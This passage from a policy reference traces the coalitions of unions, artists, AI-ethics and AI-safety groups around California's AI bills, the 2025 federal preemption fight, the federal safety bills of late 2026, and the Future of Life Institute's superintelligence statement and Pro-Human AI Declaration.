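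Support from artists and larger unions came later. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in September, and the latter argued that California's safety standards "will change the world", according to *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The Service Employees International Union also backed the bill. MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024) summarized a letter from more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians. The signatories, including J. J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, said they believed in AI's "dazzling" potential. They wrote that the bill "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone", The Verge reported.

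The actors' union SAG-AFTRA announced that Newsom had signed two bills at its headquarters on September 17, a week before the letter. AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent for digital replicas, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. The laws extended protections like those in the union's 2023 contract. Because the replica laws were already signed, the Hollywood signatories had no need to support SB 1047 in exchange for them, so their stated reason is easier to believe.

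A September letter looks more like a trade. A group of organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The National Association of Voice Actors posted the letter on its website (NAVA, 2024). Artists had an interest in AB 2013 because they can hardly sue over training, or charge for it, if they don't know what a company used. Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28 and vetoed SB 1047 the next day.

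### Academic critics and the veto

Some of the bill's opponents were academics with no company to protect. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, publicized objections from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. The researchers feared that companies would stop publishing the open models that academics study, and doubted that anyone could scientifically forecast a model's dangers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their models.

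Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected on grounds closer to those of AI-ethics critics. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she supported some provisions but thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. The Judiciary Committee's list included the best-known AI-ethics groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, as neither supporters nor opponents. Not all such critics were hostile. According to The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, later planned to pay more attention to state legislatures, including New York's, which was considering a similar bill.

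Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. It would apply strict rules to a large model's most basic functions but would not cover smaller models that might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

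Industry groups had made almost the same argument about small models in the spring. It is a good reason to add some small models to the bill, but a poor reason to leave large ones unregulated. The AI safety law Newsom signed in 2025 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which suggests that size was not his main objection. The bill and the law differ more in what they require of developers who cross that threshold.

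### SB 53 and SB 7

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group co-led by Li to propose a framework for frontier models. Wiener drew on its work for his next AI safety bill, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The bill relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The bill also protects employees who report dangers and creates a consortium to design CalCompute (California Legislature, 2025).

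SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown switch requirement and its provisions making developers liable for catastrophes. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but September's amendments removed that requirement. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

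Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill covered software that scores or ranks workers and helps managers decide whom to hire, discipline or fire. A warehouse, for example, might use a program to track how quickly each person packs boxes and recommend dismissing the slowest. SB 7 would have required the warehouse to tell workers about the program and to involve a person in any dismissal. It would also have barred the company from using software to punish people for joining a union or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

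| | SB 53 | SB 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | A few large AI developers | Employers throughout the state |
| Main requirement | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Give notice of automated systems and involve a human in discipline and firing |
| Main backers | AI safety groups and Economic Security California Action | The state labor federation |
| Main opponents | Technology business groups | Employers' associations |
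| Newsom's decision | Signed | Vetoed |

Newsom complained that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. He also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, had told The Markup she disliked relying on agency rules because they take so long to finish and enforce.

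The two vetoes are somewhat inconsistent. In 2024 Newsom wanted lawmakers to consider whether a system made critical decisions, and firing someone is certainly one. SB 7 was closer to that standard than SB 53 was. The number of organizations affected probably mattered more than the standard did. SB 53 applied to a handful of companies, at least one of which wanted it, while SB 7 would have applied to almost every large employer in the state and many small ones.

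### What unions won in 2026

McNerney tried again with SB 947, which made two significant concessions. Unlike SB 7, it did not cover job applicants or require employers to announce their automated systems in advance. Employers had to notify a worker only after relying mainly on such a system to discipline or fire them. This partly answered Newsom's complaint about unfocused notices. But employers' groups protested that the bill reversed many of the amendments they had won to SB 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026).

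The May version still contained strong restrictions. Employers could not base employment decisions on software's predictions of workers' behavior, and could use personal data to set pay only in limited circumstances. A human reviewer had to investigate independently before an employer acted mainly on the software's advice. If the reviewer found the output misleading, the employer could not use it.

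Lawmakers then appear to have weakened the bill. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarizes the version that passed and mentions neither the general ban on predicting behavior nor the limits on setting pay. It describes a human "corroborating" the software's output. A one-word change also narrowed the protection for workers who exercise their legal rights. The May version barred employers from using software to "predict or take adverse action" against these workers. The final text changed "or" to "and", so a company that only predicts who will join a union might not break the rule.

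SB 947 passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, with several other labor bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists what they do:

- SB 951 requires employers to give more information about layoffs caused by AI.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains.
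- AB 1979 keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions.

Earlier that month he had signed SB 928, which bars the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees to be human.

Most of these laws set terms for deploying AI. The labor federation said SB 947 "allows employers to use" automated systems, and it demanded human oversight. SB 928 and AB 2148 go further by prohibiting the use of AI to replace teachers, regardless of how well the software might teach. In January 2025, Gonzalez wanted to protect privacy in both break rooms and bathrooms, but AB 1331 covers only bathrooms.

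In February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries warned Newsom that he would have to be tougher on AI companies if he wanted their support for president in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he later signed seven of the nine AI bills on labor's list and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

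The threat may have persuaded Newsom to sign SB 947, but he might have signed it even without presidential ambitions, because it was narrower than the bill he had vetoed and regulating AI was popular.

### What became of the safety agenda

AI safety legislation made less dramatic progress in 2026. On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment, a requirement that had been dropped from SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that check AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Neither law adds a duty for developers to submit their models for inspection. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a news report republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary.

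OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws. It may have become more worried about safety, or it may have found a voluntary system easy to accept. It also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the laws because it thought California was getting ahead of national and international standards.

Newsom also signed AB 1864, which requires companies that make custom genetic material to check who their customers are and what they are buying, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The law addresses one of the dangers that motivated SB 1047, the use of AI to help make a biological weapon, by controlling access to the ingredients instead of regulating the AI model.

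### The unions' plan for other states

California's unions were part of a wider plan. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions, created an AI task force for its state branches, co-chaired by Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts. The federation then launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, which combined principles for lawmakers and employers with a program to educate and mobilize members. Gonzalez was already working with labor leaders in Oregon, Washington, Wisconsin and Massachusetts on workplace surveillance laws. When Newsom signed the California bills, Lynch said it was time for Massachusetts to act too.

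Union leaders sometimes sound like existential-risk critics when they describe workplace harms. In the AFL-CIO's announcement, Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", and the federation asked for "worker-centered AI safety". The harms described there are production quotas set by algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs, and the federation's leaders want AI to make work "easier, safer and more productive". A union could achieve all of these aims without any change in how companies train their most powerful models.

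### Coalition or parallel campaigns

The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 formed a coalition. Economic Security California Action wanted public computing power, its partners wanted protection from catastrophe, and they put both in the same bill. They stayed together after the veto of SB 1047, but each got less than it had asked for. SB 53 gave the safety groups disclosure without the liability in SB 1047, and it gave Economic Security California Action a plan for CalCompute instead of a working cluster.

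Labor and existential-risk groups had a much weaker connection. SAG-AFTRA and the service employees' union supported SB 1047, but there is little sign that existential-risk groups supported labor's workplace bills in return. The Senate's May 2026 list of organizations supporting SB 947 has 31 names, mostly unions but also groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy. The list doesn't include the Future of Life Institute or any of SB 1047's three sponsors. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality, is one of the few links between the two sides, having supported both SB 53 and SB 947.

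A safety group missing from a bill's list of supporters isn't necessarily indifferent to the bill. Safety groups have small staffs, and a rule about firing warehouse workers would do nothing to prevent extinction. But adding a name takes little effort, so if the two sides had agreed to support each other's bills, some of these groups would probably have signed on.

Legislators did more to connect the two agendas. McNerney wrote both SB 947 and SB 813, and Wiener voted for SB 947 in committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written by legislative staff, also opens by quoting AI company employees who had warned in a single sentence of inequality, misinformation and human extinction.

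These campaigns therefore ran mostly in parallel, though some artists and unions supported the safety bill. That made it easier for Newsom to please one group while disappointing another. In 2024 he signed the replica laws performers wanted and vetoed SB 1047, and in 2025 he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. In 2026 unions threatened his presidential prospects over their own bills.

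## The campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

California's unions and AI safety groups rarely worked on each other's bills, but in 2025 Congress nearly blocked both groups' laws. On May 22 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This is called preemption, which means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Existential-risk, labor, artist and AI-ethics critics all fought the clause, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

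### A ten-year bar on state laws

The House text would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025). The bar also covered cities and counties, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). It exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like anything else, so a state could still have prosecuted a fraud that involved a chatbot. Both sides called the clause "the AI moratorium", although it would have paused enforcement of AI laws rather than AI itself.

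Supporters of the moratorium had a reasonable complaint about state regulation. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on the way. A company that sells one model nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and a small company can afford fewer compliance lawyers than Google can. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take over AI regulation. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the moratorium did not commit it to passing one.

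Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes anything unrelated to the budget. Senators therefore rewrote the preemption clause as a funding condition, which let the commerce secretary withhold a share of $500 million in new broadband funding from any state that regulated AI. Formally, a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording also put $42 billion of existing broadband funding at risk, though the committee had specified that it did not.

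### What each group stood to lose

Artists had the most to lose from preemption of Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. Unions and music groups also worried about losing laws in other states that make developers disclose their training data. Without such laws, artists would find it "difficult or impossible" to prove that a company had used their work, according to the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter signed by SAG-AFTRA and more than 30 other organizations.

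Labor critics mostly feared losing the power to seek new state laws. The West Coast dockworkers' union, which had accepted payment from employers in 1960 to give up its work rules, told senators that the clause would prevent states from protecting workers against automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals. The AFL-CIO's transportation unions objected on similar grounds. The journalists' union, NewsGuild-CWA (2025), told senators in a letter that it "does not oppose the use of AI" and had more than three dozen contracts covering the technology. Those contracts would presumably have survived, since the clause applied to state laws, but most American workers have no union contract.

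AI-ethics critics saw the clause as a threat to rules against discrimination by software. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* uses Colorado's AI law as its main example of such rules. The ACLU pointed to protections in housing, credit, education and employment. The National Women's Law Center Action Fund was unsure whether state limits on facial recognition would survive.

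Existential-risk critics had almost no state law to defend, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and the California legislature had not yet passed SB 53. They opposed preemption to protect their chance of winning such laws later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), its government affairs chief, Jason Van Beek, complained that a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than an AI company. When the Senate rejected the ban, the institute used language that a union could have used, celebrating a victory for "American jobs, families and lives".

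### Senator Blackburn and Tennessee's musicians

Opponents needed Republican votes, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican to win over. Her main causes included children's online safety and the Nashville music industry, according to TIME (2025). On June 18 she appeared with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). Blackburn wanted a national standard but argued that until Congress passed one, states had to protect singers, songwriters and authors.

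Blackburn was also negotiating with Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, and had offered him a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, Axios (2025) reported on June 26. Cruz insisted that his text already would not affect the ELVIS Act, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). On June 29 they agreed on a five-year pause instead of a ten-year one, with exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the clause.

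The exemptions had a serious flaw because they covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, explained the problem within hours in *The AI Moratorium*. If Tennessee enforced the ELVIS Act against a company that cloned singers' voices, the company could sue, arguing that the act targets AI almost exclusively and therefore burdens it disproportionately. If a judge agreed, the exemption would not protect the law it was written for.

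Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favored the moratorium, thought instead that the new wording made such laws safer. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a supportive paper from the R Street Institute, presented the list as a clarification of exemptions that already existed. No court had to decide the question, but Arnold and Bullock have the better argument about the ELVIS Act, because a law against AI voice cloning falls mainly on companies that clone voices. Even if Chilson was right, musicians might have needed years of litigation to establish it.

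The compromise lost support on June 30. The groups it was supposed to satisfy rejected it in statements gathered in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Songwriters of North America said it still favored technology companies over creators. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, complained that the senators had written it without consulting the group. The AFL-CIO thought it was worse than the original in one respect, because the "burden" test now applied even to common law, the judge-made rules that let people sue for negligence or invasion of privacy.

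That night Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying the clause could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell sponsored the amendment that removed the clause. TIME's account emphasizes criticism from children's safety advocates, so musicians were probably only part of the reason she changed her mind.

Senators were less opposed to preemption than the 99-to-1 vote suggests. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz withdrew the compromise and then voted to remove the clause himself. Less than a week earlier, he had said he was confident it would become law. The failed deal is weak evidence that artists would refuse any exemption, because the one it offered probably would not have worked.

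### Why it is easier to agree on stopping something

Like the British campaign against the copyright exception, this was a blocking coalition, whose members agreed only on what they wanted to stop. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cantwell's staff publicized the groups' differences in a list titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

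Songwriters, dockworkers and people worried about superintelligence could defeat the moratorium together without supporting each other's laws or ranking the dangers of AI. Its defeat meant that the songwriters kept the ELVIS Act, the dockworkers could still lobby for automation laws, and the safety groups could seek laws in California again. If they had tried to write a federal AI law together, they would have had to decide which clauses to trade away when senators objected, and the songwriters might have lost their voice protections to save a rule on model testing.

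The clause's breadth made this possible. If Congress had preempted only laws on hiring software, songwriters would have had little reason to call their senators. An obvious strategy for supporters of preemption was therefore to exempt or compensate some of the groups and leave the others to fight alone.

The groups also differed in what they would accept in exchange for preemption. In their May 2025 letter, the artists noted that Congress "typically enacts a baseline of federal protection" before overriding the states. They objected to preemption without protection, which leaves room for a deal if the federal law is good enough. Other critics wanted states to stay free to do more than Congress required.

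### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The campaign group Demand Progress organized a letter against the plan. More than 250 organizations signed it, including SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The Directors Guild of America also objected in its *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025).

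In early December, congressional leaders released the defense bill without preemption. Eleven entertainment unions welcomed the decision in *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025) and said they would support a federal law that protected people across state lines and gave companies "predictability and uniformity". Industry also wanted uniformity, so the remaining disagreement was over how much protection a federal law should provide.

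On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted broadband funding for states that kept them, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order also told officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave some areas to the states. The law firm Moore & Van Allen quotes these areas as child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, with others to follow, but artists' likenesses are not among them.

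### An offer to performers

In March 2026 the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to the law firm Steptoe, the framework would exempt state laws on child safety, consumer protection, fraud and the zoning of AI infrastructure. It also offered artists more than the administration had before, calling for a federal law against abusive digital replicas and leaving the courts to decide whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

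SAG-AFTRA, which had signed the artists' letter against preemption the year before, welcomed the framework. In the statement TheWrap quotes, the union used the words "strongly support" only about the proposed law on replicas and did not mention overriding the states. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, nonetheless suggests that the union had changed sides.

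SAG-AFTRA could have accepted the offer without giving up its existing gains. It wanted Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas that the union says would preserve both the ELVIS Act and California's replica law. Performers would then have gained national protection and kept their state laws, while warehouse workers in California might have lost protections under the rest of the framework. This offer came closer to dividing the coalition than the one in 2025, although a group that praises a framework may not help pass it.

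Sen. Marsha Blackburn was meanwhile promoting her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its preemption was narrower than the White House's, and it differed from the framework on copyright and developers' liability. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by her office, lists supporters including the AI safety groups Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as the Authors Guild, Nashville songwriters and the Motion Picture Association. Groups from the blocking coalition could therefore agree on a program when a bill had something for each of them, much as SB 1047's sponsors had. However, the endorsements are a weak test of that agreement because they came long before a final vote, and no group has yet had to give anything up.

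### The letter on workers

That spring 40 organizations wrote to Congress about AI at work. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, organized the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signers warned that employers' software could discriminate against workers, invade their privacy and take away their livelihoods. They wanted federal law to set minimum protections, focused on workers' rights, but to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. They accused the administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" with the framework that SAG-AFTRA had welcomed.

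SAG-AFTRA did not sign, though the Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors did. This suggests that artists disagreed about how to treat the administration's offer, but SAG-AFTRA may have had other reasons for not signing, and its parent federation, the AFL-CIO, did sign.

The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter had gone to Congress. Little in the letter addressed the institute's main fear, an AI system that nobody could control. The signers did not ask for a pause, tests of dangerous capabilities or limits on training. An AI company could build such a system while respecting every workplace right the signers sought, and a halt to training would still let warehouses use the monitoring software they already have.

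The institute and the unions did share an interest in the "floor". The signers argued that a rigid federal law would soon be outdated and leave people exposed to new risks. That argument applies as much to frontier models as to scheduling software. By 2026 the institute's allies also had SB 53 to defend.

The institute's signature on the letter is still a small sign of solidarity. The letter defended states' powers, which also helped AI safety groups. The institute was not on that May's list of supporters of California's SB 947, which protected only workers.

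### An offer to safety critics

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years and, in exchange, imposed federal audits on the largest developers. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would have overridden California's training-data disclosure law, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites a document from Trahan's office.

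The draft offered existential-risk critics a national safety regime in exchange for giving up state laws like SB 53. They did not accept the offer. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers who had criticized the Blackburn deal, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. He argued for fixing the draft.

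Both men left room for a better deal, as the artists had a year earlier. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions also opposed the draft. Their opposition is harder to explain, because most of the state laws they wanted concern the use of AI and would probably have survived. If each group was protecting only its own laws, unions would have had less reason to object. They may have doubted that courts would distinguish laws on AI development from laws on its use, or feared that a first preemption law would make a second one easier to pass.

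### The federal bills of late 2026

Proposals that autumn still included preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By then, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

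By December the leading proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
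| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm outsiders |

The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the agency could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, one of the developments existential-risk critics fear most. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

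The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe do not cover workplace software or artists' likenesses. Unions and artists still have little reason to fight these bills, because their state laws would remain. That could change during negotiations. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Trahan's new version. If Republicans ask for preemption in return for their votes, existential-risk critics will have to decide whether to accept a national safety law that overrides the state laws of the groups that helped them in 2025.

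## The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute has twice asked a range of people similar to those who fought preemption to agree on what they want, not only on what to stop. In October 2025 it published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. In March 2026 it released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of more than thirty principles. Unions, churches, parents' groups and activists from both ends of American politics have endorsed the declaration.

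### One sentence with two conditions

The statement of October 22, 2025 is a conditional moratorium, because its ban on developing superintelligence would end once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* called the statement a moratorium at the time.

Both conditions have to hold, so developers would have to keep waiting if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it. That gives people who don't expect AI to kill anyone a reason to sign. In a note above the statement, the Future of Life Institute lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and extinction among the dangers. A union member could accept that a superintelligence was perfectly controllable and still withhold support because it would take every job. For some existential-risk critics,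 the first condition would be enough. A supporter writes in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that the risk of everyone dying, or of losing control over the future, would have to be "very low", though not zero.

The statement leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, how public support would be measured, and whether the public means one country or the whole world. A strict enough judge could keep the moratorium in place forever. The institute has also defined superintelligence in two ways. The note defines it as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) uses "most" instead. A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not plan a kindergarten lesson might meet the second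 definition and not the first.

More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, and the total later passed 71,000. Early signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

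Signatories gave quite different reasons for supporting the same sentence. Bengio described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so enough safety research could end his objection. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Proof of safety would answer only the first of those objections. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", and said this was what companies really meant by superintelligence. Rules for chatbots and advertising might satisfy him even if companies kept training more powerful models.

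### Ninety people in New Orleans

The longer text came out of several workshops and a meeting of about 90 people at a Marriott in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited them.

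The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had drawn up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, whose endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to dominate such events because of their size and money. Leaving the companies out probably made agreement easier, and 94 percent of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration. But it also meant that nobody at the New Orleans meeting could grant what the declaration asks for, so the attendees could bargain only with each other. The Writers Guild, by contrast, got a contract in return for giving up its demand that AI never write scripts.

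Unions contributed more to the drafting than to the meeting. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped write the text. She told Nguyen that her union had talked with Tegmark for months and that the Future of Life Institute's views were remarkably close to the "common sense guardrails" the union already wanted for AI in schools. The meeting's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists only one labor organization among the participants, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which sent a policy manager. The Future of Life Institute sent twelve staff members, including one responsible for labor outreach.

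The institute also wrote the preamble, which contrasts a "race to replace" people with a path on which trustworthy AI tools make them more capable. The campaign site Ekō, which runs a public petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, tells supporters it is no wonder many people call themselves "anti-AI", then offers the declaration as a better path. Joe Allen, a former technology editor for Bannon's *War Room* show, told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites" (*Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*).

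### What the principles ask for

Published accounts disagree on the number of principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, gives 34. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), gives 33. The difference probably comes from the New Orleans draft, which lists the principle "Capability Honesty" under two headings. The published text lists it once, for a total of 33.

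The table sorts them by what each would require, using the categories from the start of this reference.

| Kind of demand | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional moratorium | 1 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
| Prohibition of a kind of system or a use | 5 | No systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown; no exploiting children's emotional attachment; no legal personhood for AI |
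| Deployment terms | 15 | Off-switches, safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI content, liability for developers |
| Limits on corporate power | 5 | No monopolies, no bailouts, no undue influence over regulation |
| General aims | 7 | AI should empower its users and respect their liberty |

Several principles could go in a different row. One is that AI should not replace family, friendship and faith communities. It could be a general aim that requires nothing specific, but a legislator could also read it as a reason to ban AI companions. On any reasonable count, though, most of the declaration is about how companies build and sell AI, and very little of it would stop them from doing so.

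One of the five prohibitions is in a way stricter than the demand about superintelligence. The declaration rules out systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve", and names no condition that would end the ban. A company that had convinced every safety researcher that superintelligence could be built safely could apply to build one, but still could not let it improve itself. How much this would restrict companies depends on what "autonomously" means. They already use AI to help build its successors, and Dario Amodei's plan would let them continue after a wait. If a person approved each step, the process might no longer count as autonomous, or the approval might be a formality.

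Labor and artist critics got less specific language than parents did. Seven principles deal with childhood, relationships and chatbots. Only one mentions work directly, calling for democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms it. None covers collective bargaining, employer surveillance or the staffing rules that nurses and dockworkers have fought for. SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration, which calls for labels on AI content and for people to control their personal data, but has no principle on payment for digital replicas or for training on creative work. The union had contracts and bills to address those payments, so it could support the declaration without depending on it.

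### The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement

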